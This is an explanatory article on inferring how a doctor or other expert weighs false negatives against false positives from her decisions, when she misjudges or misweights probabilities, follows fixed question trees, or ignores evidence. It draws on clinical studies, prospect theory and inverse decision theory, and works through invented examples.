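Morgan and colleagues also described realistic patients to the practitioners and compared their estimates with ranges that an expert panel drew from the medical literature. For three of the scenarios, they asked the practitioners whether they would treat the patient.

| Patient | Probability from the literature | Median estimate | Would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
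| Suspected pneumonia, negative chest X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Chest pain, positive exercise stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 78.1% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection, positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 71.1% |

An observer who knows the literature would read the last row as evidence that most practitioners have a c of 0.083 or less, meaning they consider a missed urinary infection at least 11 times as bad as needless antibiotics. But a practitioner who believes the probability of infection is 80% could prescribe antibiotics with any c up to 0.8, so she might even consider needless antibiotics four times as bad as a missed infection. The published figures don't show whether the practitioners with the highest estimates were the ones who would treat, so this comparison describes a typical respondent, not each individual.

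Morgan and colleagues took each practitioner's probability estimates before and after a test and calculated the likelihood ratio she had implicitly used. The median for a positive urine culture was 9.0, the same as in the literature. Most of the error was already in the estimates made before any test. The median initial estimate for the pneumonia patient was 80%, when the evidence supported 25–42%. That inflates the odds by a factor of 5.5 to 12, and a doctor who interpreted every later test perfectly would still carry the whole factor into her treatment threshold. For the stress test, the practitioners also misread the result, using a likelihood ratio of 21 when the literature gives 2.0 to 2.7. Because the bias varies with the disease and the test, an observer can't correct a doctor's record with one number.

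The overestimation also seems to occur outside American practice. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul, whose estimates in all six scenarios were higher than the evidence supported.

### Judgements pulled towards the middle

Psychologists have found a different pattern in many laboratory tasks. People overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, whether they are judging frequencies, rating their own confidence or choosing between gambles, according to the review of earlier work in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative* Frequency. A straight line in log-odds describes the pattern well:

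ln[r/(1 − r)] = η ln[q/(1 − q)] + (1 − η) ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].

*Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* explains the two parameters, p₀ and η. The judged and true probabilities agree at p₀. Elsewhere, a slope η below 1 pulls judgements towards p₀, and a slope above 1 pushes them away.

To find where such an expert starts to act, set r = c and solve for q. If p₀ is 0.5, the last term is zero and

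t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)]^(1/η).

With η = 0.5, the observer infers the square of the true cost ratio. A doctor who considers a false negative 3 times as bad as a false positive seems to consider it 9 times as bad, and a true ratio of 9 becomes 81. If she considers the errors equally bad, the observer still infers the correct ratio. This last result depends on p₀. If judgements are drawn towards 0.2 instead, a doctor with c = 0.5 and η = 0.5 waits until the true probability is 0.8, and seems to consider a false positive 4 times as bad as a false negative. In general, when beliefs are drawn towards p₀, the inferred c moves away from it.

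A pull towards 50% could explain only part of what Morgan and colleagues found. It could turn a urinary infection risk of under 1% into an estimate of 20%, but not a pneumonia risk of 42% into an estimate of 80%. An observer who used the laboratory correction, with p₀ at 0.5, would leave most of the pneumonia error in place.

### Weighting probabilities that the expert knows

So far the expert has been wrong about q. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe choices between gambles, concerns people who know the probabilities and give them distorted weight anyway. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students chose between gambles and certain sums. The typical student regarded a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $84. Tversky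 and Kahneman described such choices with the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion. The median γ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

Now give these weights to a doctor. If she treats, she risks a cost of c with probability 1 − q. If she doesn't, she risks a cost of 1 − c with probability q. She treats when

c × w(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c) × w(q).

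Exchanging p and 1 − p leaves the denominator of w unchanged, so it cancels, and what remains is c(1 − q)^γ ≤ (1 − c)q^γ. Her true threshold is therefore

t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)]^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.69, the results are as follows.

| True cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive | c | True probability at which she starts to act | Ratio the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
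| 3 | 0.25 | 17% | 4.9 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 4.0% | 24 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.35% | about 280 |

In the third row, the doctor gives the 4% chance of a heart attack a weight of 0.097 and the 96% chance of no heart attack a weight of 0.87. Multiplying these weights by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively gives the same amount, so she is indifferent at 4%. Tversky and Kahneman report that their function fits reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The third row is just outside this range and the fourth is far outside it. Many medical thresholds also lie outside it.

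The calculation uses the costs as the expert feels them. If 9 to 1 were instead a ratio of sums of money, the inferred ratio would fall from 24 to about 16, because the students' dislike of a loss grew less than in proportion to its size, with a median exponent of 0.88. If the doctor thought of correct decisions as gains rather than of errors as losses, γ would be 0.61 and the inferred ratio 37. These medians are also an unreliable basis for correcting one doctor's record. When the students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

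The derivation assumes that the doctor compares the two errors for one patient at a time. Gezici and Varshney (2018), in *On the Optimality of Likelihood Ratio Test for Prospect Theory Based Binary Hypothesis Testing*, instead analyse how someone who distorts probabilities and costs in this way chooses a decision rule. An expert without these distortions can always do best with a fixed cut-off on the likelihood ratio. They prove that this may not hold for an expert with them. Her best rule sometimes requires choosing at random between two cut-offs, which an observer could easily mistake for carelessness.

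### A few questions in a fixed order

Many experts may never form a probability at all. At one Michigan hospital, doctors worried about lawsuits sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed it, as *The power of simplicity* recounts. The hospital first tried a chart of some 50 probabilities, which the doctors disliked because they didn't understand it. Two researchers, Green and Mehr, then designed a procedure with three questions:

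1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in a part of the trace called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, a regular bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other risk factors? If so, the patient goes to the unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer either gives a decision or leads to the next question, and both answers to the last question give a decision. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, kept Green and Mehr's questions in the same order and changed only which answers ended the search, which gives four trees. They measured each tree's bias on data from 89 patients. The measure is zero for a neutral rule and falls as the rule sends more patients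 to the unit. The four trees scored 0.37, −0.31, −0.88 and −1.47, and Green and Mehr's own tree was the one at −0.88.

An invented example shows what an observer would infer from this. Suppose that a quarter of patients need the unit, and that doctors check three signs. Each sign is present in 80% of the patients who need the unit and 20% of those who don't, independently of the other two. The probability of needing the unit is 0.5% with no signs, 7.7% with one, 57% with two and 96% with all three.

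| First sign | Second sign | Patients sent to the unit | Values of c that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If present, send | If present, send | Any sign present | 0.005 to 0.077 |
| If present, send | If absent, don't send | First sign, or both of the others | 0.077 |
| If absent, don't send | If present, send | First sign and at least one other | 0.57 |
| If absent, don't send | If absent, don't send | All three signs | 0.57 to 0.96 |

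The second row has the structure of the coronary care tree. A doctor who follows it seems to consider a false negative 12 times as bad as a false positive. A colleague who follows the third row asks the same questions in the same order, yet seems to consider a false positive slightly worse than a false negative. If they each learned their tree from a wall chart, the difference is not evidence about their values.

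Luan and colleagues prove a general rule about these biases. If two trees have the same questions in the same order, the one that calls for action at the first exit where they differ will call for action in at least as many cases as the other, whatever the later exits are. For example, one tree might call for action whenever the first sign is present and otherwise make action as difficult as possible, while another rules out action whenever the first sign is absent and otherwise makes it as easy as possible. Everyone for whom the second tree calls for action has the first sign, so the first tree calls for action for all of them too. A designer who chooses the first exit for convenience has therefore already settled much of the trade-off between errors.

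Designers sometimes choose trees on other grounds. Hozo, Djulbegovic and colleagues, in *Towards theory integration*, note that two standard methods of building trees select questions for predictive accuracy, without accounting for the consequences of right and wrong decisions. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* describes trees for predicting delirium after surgery, whose developers preferred the version with the fewest questions when several performed about equally well. Luan and colleagues, however, present the exits as a way for people to adapt a tree to the costs they face. A doctor who chose her exits for that reason would reveal only rough information about c, because three questions in a fixed order allow just four settings.

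The trees may also describe how experts decide when nobody has given them a chart to follow. Luan and colleagues cite a study by Dhami of 342 bail hearings in two London courts. Trees with three questions predicted the judges' decisions better than a linear model that used all 25 available pieces of information. For one court, the tree's decision was custody or conditions if the prosecution had asked for them or opposed bail, if a previous court had imposed them, or if the police had. Every exit before the last is punitive, which is the harshest arrangement those questions allow. An observer might infer that the judges greatly feared releasing the wrong person, but they may have been deferring to other people, in which case the inferred costs belong partly to prosecutors and police.

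### Regret and the treatment threshold

Clinical researchers have their own explanations of why doctors' thresholds differ from those that published benefits and harms imply. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, combine a deliberate system, which calculates expected outcomes, with an intuitive one, which registers only that an outcome is possible and so gives both possibilities a weight of one half. Let B be the benefit of treating an ill patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one, as the literature reports them. B′ and H′ are the same quantities as intuition perceives them, coloured by anticipated regret, and g is the weight on intuition. The doctor is indifferent when

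(g/2)(B′ − H′) + (1 − g)[qB − (1 − q)H] = 0,

which gives a threshold of

t = H/(B + H) + [g/(2(1 − g))] × (H′ − B′)/(B + H).

The first term is the ordinary threshold, c, calculated from the published figures. The second term raises the threshold if the harms feel larger than the benefits and lowers it if they feel smaller.

The main example is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many deaths but can cause fatal bleeding, and the published figures imply a treatment threshold somewhere between a 1.6% and a 22.2% probability of embolism. Most experts, however, recommend waiting until the probability exceeds 95%. The model reproduces this with g = 0.77 and a perceived harm ten percentage points greater than the perceived benefit, which puts the threshold at 96.6%. An observer would infer from this that a false positive is 28 times as bad as a false negative,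 although even the least favourable published figures make a missed embolism 3.5 times as bad as needless treatment. But the researchers picked these values for illustration, and at g = 0.78 the threshold passes 100% and the doctor treats nobody. Because the parameters can be chosen so freely, the model can fit almost any threshold, so its agreement with the experts' recommendation is weak evidence that doctors think this way.

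Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, later tested the idea on actual choices. They gave 41 physicians six cases, three of possible pulmonary embolism and three of leukaemia that might return, and varied the benefits and harms of treatment within each set. They also told the physicians the probability above which treatment is justified. The chance of embolism was 50% in all three cases, yet every physician chose to treat when the benefits were large relative to the harms, and 39% did when the benefits were relatively small. For leukaemia, the corresponding figures were 88% and 20%.

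The physicians also used two sliders to rate how much they would regret failing to help an ill patient and harming a healthy one. For each decision, the researchers calculated three thresholds and checked which ones agreed with the physician's choice. The threshold based on published benefits and harms agreed with 68% of the 246 decisions, the threshold based on the physician's own regret ratings with 76%, and the dual-process threshold with 85%.

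The comparison is less damaging to expected utility than it looks. The published figures favoured treatment in all six cases, so the expected utility model could never predict a refusal. The regret model uses the same formula but replaces the published numbers with each physician's own ratings, which gave it an obvious advantage in predicting disagreement between physicians. In the embolism case with the least favourable balance, the median physician rated the two regrets almost equally, which implies a threshold of about 50%, the same as the stated probability. Hozo and colleagues point out that the two models coincide whenever regret is proportional to the loss of utility. In that case the regret ratings measure c directly, and a physician who follows them is not making an error. The dual-process result is more interesting, because the researchers calculated g from the gap between the other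 two thresholds and did not fit it to the decisions. But 41 people making six choices each can't establish much about the mechanism.

### Does it help to ask for the expert's probabilities?

If a mistaken belief drives the decisions, the observer can ask for that belief and use r in place of q. The doctor who neglects base rates treats everyone for whom she states a probability of 0.5 or more, so the bracket narrows around her true c of 0.5. The observer needn't know what kind of mistake she makes. The same remedy works for the inflated pneumonia estimates and for judgements pulled towards the middle, as long as the doctor reports the belief she acts on.

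Asking experts to state their probabilities does not reveal c when they weight probabilities. Suppose two doctors have c = 0.1, but one's judgements are pulled towards 0.5 with η = 0.69, while the other judges correctly and weights probabilities with γ = 0.69. The two threshold formulas are identical, so both doctors start to treat at a true probability of 4%. Asked about a patient at that threshold, the first says 10%, which reveals her c. The second says 4%, as would an unbiased doctor who considered a false negative 24 times as bad as a false positive. Stated probabilities would not have explained the embolism decisions either, because every physician saw the same 50%.

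An expert who follows a decision tree may state a probability that played no part in the decision. Participants' comments suggested to Morgan and colleagues that practitioners often don't think in terms of probability. An observer would learn more by having such a doctor list the questions she asks, in order.

People may also adjust a probability to fit what they want to do, so it matters when they report it. If a doctor with c = 0.1 treats a patient at 10% and then reports 30% to justify it, the observer's estimate will be too high. There is evidence from language models that stakes can distort stated beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small models for the probability of an event in 200 cases, first from the evidence alone and then in a fresh conversation that also gave the costs of each error. The models changed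 their probabilities when the costs were included, and often chose actions that contradicted even the new probabilities. These results don't show how people respond to assigned costs. A doctor also can't give an estimate before she knows the stakes, as a model can, because she already knows how serious a missed heart attack is when she opens the file.

The alternative is to infer beliefs and costs together from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for simulated agents that move around a simple grid, hold false beliefs and tend to overvalue immediate rewards. It notes that a few observed actions often fail to single out one set of preferences. With yes-or-no decisions, even unlimited data from one caseload yield only one threshold, which depends on both c and the bias. For base-rate neglect, a second caseload can separate the two: thresholds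 of 0.1 where 10% of patients are ill and 0.5 where half are ill imply c = 0.5 and complete neglect. A second caseload does not help with probability weighting, because the base rate does not appear in the formula.

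## Can costs be recovered from an expert who ignores or misweighs evidence?

The doctor who never looks at heart tracings may still make the best possible use of the evidence she does look at. If so, an observer can often work out c, even though the Boltzmann model does not fit her decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell model such an expert as choosing from a limited set of decision rules, called a hypothesis class, which might include only rules that ignore the tracing. She picks the rule in the class with the lowest expected loss, though a better rule may exist outside it. The model also fits a doctor whose hospital lacks the equipment for a tracing, or one who looks at all the evidence but combines it crudely.

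### A doctor who reads one sign out of two

Suppose that two signs, A and B, help to predict an illness. The doctor in this invented example looks only at A.

| Signs present | Share of patients | True risk | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15% | 0.8 | Treat |
| A only | 15% | 0.2 | Treat |
| B only | 7% | 0.3 | Don't treat |
| Neither | 63% | 0.02 | Don't treat |

Her c is 0.4, so she considers a false negative 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. If she used both signs, she would treat only the patients who have both. Since she sees only A, she has four rules to choose from. Her expected loss per patient is 0.327 if she treats everyone, 0.110 if she treats nobody, 0.357 if she treats only patients without A, and 0.080 if she treats only patients with A, so she chooses the last rule.

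An observer who compares these decisions with the true risks sees her treat patients at 0.2 and turn away patients at 0.3. The threshold that conflicts with the fewest decisions lies above 0.02 and no higher than 0.2. It conflicts with her decisions only for patients with B alone, who are 7% of the total, while the next best threshold conflicts with 15% of her decisions. The observer would conclude that she considers a false negative between 4 and 49 times as bad as a false positive. Choosing the threshold with the fewest conflicts finds c when an expert errs at random, but it fails here however many decisions the observer collects, because her errors all fall on the same kinds of patient.

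Now suppose the observer knows that she looks only at A. Half of the patients with A also have B, so the risk for someone with A is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. One in ten of the patients without A has B, so their risk is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. She treats the first group and not the second, so her c is above 0.048 and no higher than 0.5. This range contains the true value and is consistent with all her decisions.

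The range is wide because a single sign gives only two levels of risk. If she relied on a graded measurement such as blood pressure, the observer would see her decisions at many levels of risk and could narrow the range.

An observer who knew c could also improve on her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell give this as one reason to infer an expert's costs when her decisions are flawed and not worth copying. With c = 0.4, treating only the patients who have both signs would reduce the expected loss from 0.080 to 0.050. But an observer who knows only that c is between 0.048 and 0.5 can't justify that change, because a doctor with c below 0.2 is right to treat patients who have A alone.

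### The induced posterior probability

Laidlaw and Russell extend this calculation to other hypothesis classes. The observer first finds the best rule in the class for each value of c. As c rises from 0 towards 1, the value at which the best rule stops treating a given patient is that patient's induced posterior probability, q_H(x), where H is the hypothesis class. The expert treats the patient when q_H(x) is above c and does not when it is below. The observer can therefore bracket c as for an optimal expert, using q_H in place of q.

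Patients with sign A make up 30% of the caseload, and half of them are ill. Treating them all adds 0.15c to the expected loss through needless treatment, and treating none of them adds 0.15(1 − c) through missed illness. The two amounts are equal at c = 0.5, so as c rises past 0.5 the best rule switches from "treat if A is present" to "treat nobody". This switching point is also the probability of illness given A. Whenever the class consists of all the rules that use certain features, the induced posterior is the probability of illness given those features.

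The definition also covers an expert who sees all the evidence but weighs it badly. Suppose a doctor gives one point for each sign, although B indicates a higher risk than A. The risk is 0.02 at no points, 0.23 at one point and 0.8 at two. If her c is 0.22, she treats everyone with at least one point. An observer who assumed she was an optimal expert would find her decisions consistent with any threshold on the true risk above 0.02 and up to 0.2, a range that excludes 0.22. The induced posteriors give a range of 0.02 to 0.23, which includes her actual c. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the observer has the right expert model.

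Fast-and-frugal trees also form a hypothesis class. In the earlier example, a doctor who checked three signs in a fixed order could choose among four trees to decide whom to send to the coronary care unit. An observer who compared her decisions with the true risks would infer the ranges for her costs in the middle column below. If she chose the tree that best suited her costs, the observer should use the ranges in the right-hand column instead.

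| Patients she sends to the unit | c, if she is an optimal expert | c, if she picked the best of the four trees |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign present | 0.005 to 0.077 | Up to 0.077 |
| First sign, or both of the others | 0.077 | 0.077 to 0.25 |
| First sign and at least one other | 0.57 | 0.25 to 0.57 |
| All three signs | 0.57 to 0.96 | 0.57 or more |

The value of 0.25 is the average risk of the patients whose treatment changes between the second tree and the third. Some of them have only the first sign and a risk of 7.7%, while others have both of the remaining signs and a risk of 57%. No tree in the class separates these two groups, so the doctor has to admit both or neither. A doctor who uses the second tree might therefore consider a false negative only 3 times as bad as a false positive, even though her decisions taken at face value imply 12 times.

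### Why the best rules have to be nested

The induced posterior exists only if the expert drops patients from treatment as c rises and never adds any. Laidlaw and Russell call this condition monotonicity. Rules based on a fixed set of features satisfy it because a higher c only raises the cut-off on the same list of risks. The four trees also satisfy it.

It fails for a doctor who has time to check only one sign and picks the more useful one. In the caseload with signs A and B, if she relies on A, she misses ill patients who make up 3.4% of the caseload and needlessly treats another 15%. If she relies on B, the figures are 4.3% and 7.9%. She does better with A if her c is between 0.048 and 0.11, and with B if it is between 0.11 and 0.64. So as c rises past 0.11, she starts treating patients who have only B. Such a patient has no single switching point, and so no induced posterior.

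This doctor's choice of sign is evidence about her error costs. If she treats the patients with A when she could have checked B instead, she considers a false negative at least 8 times as bad as a false positive. If A is the only sign she can check, she may consider the two errors equally bad. She makes the same decisions in both situations, so the observer has to find out both that she overlooks B and why.

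### How much data a known class requires

Laidlaw and Russell prove that when the observer knows the class and it is monotone, the bound for an optimal expert, log(2/δ) / (p_c ε) decisions, still holds. The argument is the same, except that p_c now measures how many cases have an induced posterior close to c.

Ignoring evidence can make an expert's costs harder or easier to infer. With sign A alone, no patient has an induced posterior between 0.048 and 0.5, so additional decisions will never narrow the range. But suppose a blood test settles every case and the doctor never looks at it. An observer would learn nothing about c from an optimal expert's decisions, because she would never be in doubt. The doctor who ignores the test is often in doubt, so an observer who knows which evidence she uses can learn c from her decisions.

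The observer also has less to estimate. To interpret the decisions of a doctor who looks only at A, the observer needs to know only how often patients with and without A are ill, not what B or any other result in the file adds to the prediction.

### When the observer doesn't know what the expert overlooks

Often an observer only suspects that a doctor ignores something. The observer can then list several hypothesis classes, look for a rule in any of them that reproduces the doctor's decisions, and take the value of c for which that rule is best. This works for the doctor who looks only at A. A doctor who looked only at B would decide differently about the 22% of patients who have exactly one sign.

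Costs can't always be recovered from such an expert, because Laidlaw and Russell prove that two experts with c = 2/5 and c = 3/5 can use different features and still decide identically in every case. For example, this could happen in an invented caseload where two tests divide the patients into the same two halves, and within each half both results of a test are equally common.

| | Lower half | Upper half |
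|---|---|---|
| Risk given test 1 alone | 0.25 or 0.35 | 0.45 or 0.95 |
| Risk given test 2 alone | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.65 or 0.75 |
| Share who are ill | 30% | 70% |

A doctor with c = 0.4 who reads only test 1 treats everyone in the upper half, and so does a doctor with c = 0.6 who reads only test 2. An observer who assumes that the doctor reads only test 1 concludes that c is between 0.35 and 0.45, so the doctor is more worried about false negatives. An observer who assumes test 2 concludes that c is between 0.55 and 0.65, so the doctor is more worried about false positives. Both assumptions fit every decision. Tests with more finely graded results could narrow both ranges as much as the observer likes, but the ranges would still not overlap.

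An exact coincidence of this kind is unlikely in practice, but a near coincidence also makes the doctors hard to tell apart. If the two tests supported different decisions for only one patient in a thousand, the observer would need about a thousand decisions to find one that distinguished the doctors. If the doctors also made occasional mistakes, one such patient would not be enough. With a log of which test results each doctor opened, the observer could tell them apart much faster.

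### A condition that rules out the coincidence

Laidlaw and Russell exclude such cases with a condition called minimum-disagreement smoothness. The minimum disagreement is the smallest share of cases in which the expert's actual rule differs from a rule in a rival hypothesis class, considering only rules that are best in that class for some value of c. The condition uses a constant, α, to limit how fast this share may grow as the expert's c changes. A rival class that can reproduce her rule exactly must therefore also be able to reproduce the rules she would follow with other values of c.

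The doctors with the two tests violate this condition. If the doctor who reads test 1 had a c of 0.5 instead of 0.4, she would treat only the patients with a risk of 0.95 on that test, a quarter of the total. These patients' results on test 2 could fall anywhere in its upper range, so no rule based on test 2 picks them out.

The condition helps because of the patients at the margin, whom an expert treats when her loss parameter is c but would not treat if it were slightly higher, at c + ε. Their average true risk must lie between c and c + ε. If it were below c, she would do better not to treat them at c, and if it were above c + ε, she would do better to treat them at c + ε. This is true whatever evidence she uses, as long as her rule at each value is the best in her class. When a rival class can imitate her at both values, its marginal patients are nearly the same people, with nearly the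 same average risk, so the rival class implies nearly the same c.

Under this condition, Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can find c to within ε from a number of decisions of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (V + log(1/δ)) / p_c,

leaving out some logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension of all the candidate rules taken together. This is a standard measure of flexibility, equal to the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of decisions.

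Because of the 1/ε² term, halving the error can take four times as many decisions. The marginal patients between c and c + ε make up roughly a share p_c ε of the caseload. A rival class can imply a c that is wrong by ε even if its rules differ from the expert's in only about ε times that many cases, so the observer has to detect disagreements that occur in about p_c ε² of all decisions. Improving the precision from 0.05 to 0.01 might take 25 times as many decisions, compared with 5 times as many for an optimal expert. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so an observer can't use it to work out how many files to read.

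It is unclear whether the observer needs this many. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) describes the rate as tight, and the text of Laidlaw and Russell's appendix also gives a lower bound that grows as 1/ε². But the lower bound in the theorem they prove there grows only as 1/ε, so a better method might need fewer than the known one as the required precision increases.

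### A few features out of many

The list of possible blind spots can be very long. If a doctor uses two of ten test results, there are 45 pairs she might be using. If she uses five of a hundred, there are more than 75 million combinations.

Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed grows much more slowly than this. For an expert who uses at most s of d features, it grows in proportion to s log d if the other conditions hold. Each combination of features contributes one nested series of rules, and a nested series can divide m cases in at most m + 1 ways. Nearly all the flexibility therefore comes from the number of combinations, which is at most d^s for rules with exactly s features. The VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is at most s log d.

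The value of s log d is 4.6 for two of ten test results and 23 for five of a hundred. The observer would therefore need about five times as many decisions, even though the list of possible blind spots is more than a million times as long. Calculating the risk of illness for each combination of results may be harder than collecting the decisions, because a reliable calculation requires a great many patients with known outcomes.

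### An expert who makes poor use of what she sees

All these results require the expert to choose the best rule in her class. A doctor who looks only at A must know, or act as if she knew, that half of the patients with A are ill. If she also neglects base rates, the induced posterior will be as misleading as the true risk was for the doctors who misjudged probabilities.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the expert and the observer know the distribution of cases. This assumption matters more when a doctor ignores evidence, because the risk given the signs she reads depends on how common the ignored signs are among those patients. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.6 ignores B and trained at a hospital where five in six patients with A also had B. The risk given A was 0.7 there, so she learned to treat patients with A. She then moves to the hospital in the first example, where the risk given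 A is 0.5, and keeps her old rule. The observer concludes that her c is at most 0.5, which would mean she considers a false negative at least as bad as a false positive. She actually considers a false positive 1.5 times as bad as a false negative. The risk for each combination of signs is the same at both hospitals, so a doctor who read both signs could have kept her old rule without treating the wrong patients.

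Laidlaw and Russell's results for restricted experts do not hold for an expert who learns her rule by minimising a surrogate loss instead of the number or cost of her errors. A surrogate loss is a smoother penalty that depends on how far each case's score is from the right side of the cut-off. Most learning algorithms use one because it is hard to minimise errors directly. Most small adjustments to a rule change no decisions, and then one adjustment suddenly changes a decision. People might learn in a similar way to these algorithms, for example if a confident mistake troubles them more than a hesitant one.

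Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, explain what goes wrong. Suppose a doctor considers the two errors equally bad, and her hospital requires that if she treats a patient, she also treats everyone older. Young patients rarely come in unless they are seriously ill.

| Age group | Share of patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10% | 0.95 |
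| Middle-aged | 45% | 0.3 |
| Old | 45% | 0.9 |

Without the age requirement, she would treat the young and the old. Her best rule under the requirement is to treat only the old, which gives 27.5% of patients the wrong decision, compared with 36.5% if she treated everyone.

To choose between these rules, she must weigh the benefit of treating the young patients against the harm of treating middle-aged patients needlessly. With equal error costs, a group's correct weight is its share of patients times |2q − 1|. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in favour of treating everyone and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 against. The quadratic loss, a common surrogate, squares |2q − 1|. This gives 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 in favour and 0.45 × 0.16 = 0.072 against, so a doctor who minimised this loss would treat everyone. The losses used in logistic regression and AdaBoost lead to the same choice.

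An observer who knew about the age requirement, but not about the surrogate, would look at the average risk of the young and middle-aged patients, which is 0.42, and conclude that the doctor's c is at most 0.42. This would imply that she considers a false negative at least 1.4 times as bad as a false positive. The mistake arises only because she has both a restriction and a surrogate loss. If she could treat any group, all these losses would lead her to the same rule.

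Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, of the surrogate losses in common use, only the hinge loss always ranks restricted rules in the correct order, even when the two errors have different costs. The hinge loss is used in classification algorithms called support vector machines. It can still fail if the score is restricted as well as the decisions, for example if the score has to rise in a straight line with age. An observer can look up which loss an expert minimises if the expert is a computer program, but has no equivalent way to check this for a doctor.

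### Treating missing evidence as a random threshold

Robertson and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the hypothesis class. They treat an expert who lacks some of the evidence as if she knew the true risk and drew a new threshold at random for each patient. They prove that for any expert who acts more often as the true risk rises, exactly one distribution of thresholds fits her behavior. The method therefore also applies to a doctor who knows something that isn't in the file, a panel whose members disagree, and an expert who makes random mistakes. The observer can then look for the median threshold, which is the expert's crossover point.

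The doctor who looks only at A violates the condition, because she treats every patient at 0.2 and none at 0.3. With many graded signs, such reversals may average out, but the crossover point can still be far from c.

Suppose a patient's risk is the sum of two independent parts, each spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the doctor can see only one of them. She assumes the average, 0.2, for the hidden part. With c = 0.25, she treats when the visible part is at least 0.05. Among patients whose true risk is 0.1, the visible part is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, so she treats half of them. This puts the crossover point at 0.1, so she seems to consider a false negative 9 times as bad as a false positive when she actually considers it 3 times as bad. She sees low-risk patients as closer to average than they are, so she treats more of them than she would if she saw both parts.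 An observer who knew which part she could see would recover 0.25 from the induced posteriors.

To deal with this gap, Robertson and colleagues assume that, for experts with missing evidence, the crossover point matches the threshold the expert considers right. They allow that she may adjust her answers to make the two match, so that the algorithm learns what she wants. A doctor can do this only if she knows that an algorithm is learning from her, so an observer reading her old files has no reason to expect that she did.

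They also tested their method on a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each, using simulated experts who considered a random selection of the measurements. Their method chooses which cases to show the expert, while the ordinary method takes cases as they come. With experts who used 15 measurements, their method's estimate of the threshold after 30 decisions was off by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.174 for the ordinary method. With experts who used all 30 measurements, the average errors were 0.047 and 0.195.

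These figures are weak evidence on whether the method can correct for missing evidence. Robertson and colleagues measured the errors against the threshold that the ordinary method found on the whole training set, so the errors would not reveal a bias common to both methods. The experts may also have lost little by ignoring half of the measurements, since several measurements, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, largely duplicate one another. The researchers did not test the method on human experts.

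## How much harm does a wrong model of the expert do?

An observer with a wrong model of the expert may misjudge c, and so misdescribe how a doctor weighs the two kinds of error. If a hospital then uses the estimate as its treatment threshold, it may also make worse decisions about new patients. Measuring these harms separately is useful because a poor estimate sometimes still leads to nearly optimal decisions.

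### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

Suppose 80% of a doctor's patients have q = 0.1 and the other 20% have q = 0.5. The doctor is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and c = 0.3, so she considers a false negative 2.3 times as bad as a false positive. She treats 12% of the low-risk patients and 88% of the high-risk ones, or 27% of all patients. The observer has unlimited records but assumes a value for β instead of estimating it, and picks the c that makes the recorded decisions most likely.

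Write y = 1 for a patient she treats and y = 0 for one she doesn't, and let P be the model's probability of treatment. The logarithm of the likelihood of one decision is

yβ(q − c) − ln(1 + exp(β(q − c))),

and its derivative with respect to c is −β(y − P). Added up over all patients, this is zero when the predicted number of treatments equals the actual number. With β fixed, then, the maximum-likelihood estimate of c depends on how many patients she treated but not on which ones. The observer has gone back to matching the overall rate of acting, which was already unreliable when the expert made random slips.

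| Assumed β | Estimated c | Predicted treatment at q = 0.1 | Predicted treatment at q = 0.5 | False negative relative to a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 25% | 34% | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.52 | 22% | 48% | 0.9 times as bad |
| 10 (correct) | 0.30 | 12% | 88% | 2.3 times as bad |
| 30 | 0.18 | 9% | 100% | 4.6 times as bad |
| 100 | 0.12 | 9% | 100% | 7.1 times as bad |

If the doctor had β = 30 and c = 0.3, she would treat almost none of the low-risk patients and only 20% of patients overall. She actually treats 27%. An observer who believes that she rarely slips must attribute the extra treatments to her values, and so lowers the estimate of c towards 0.1. With β = 3 and c = 0.3, she would treat 41% of patients. An observer who believes that she is this erratic finds 27% surprisingly low and concludes that she must dislike needless treatment.

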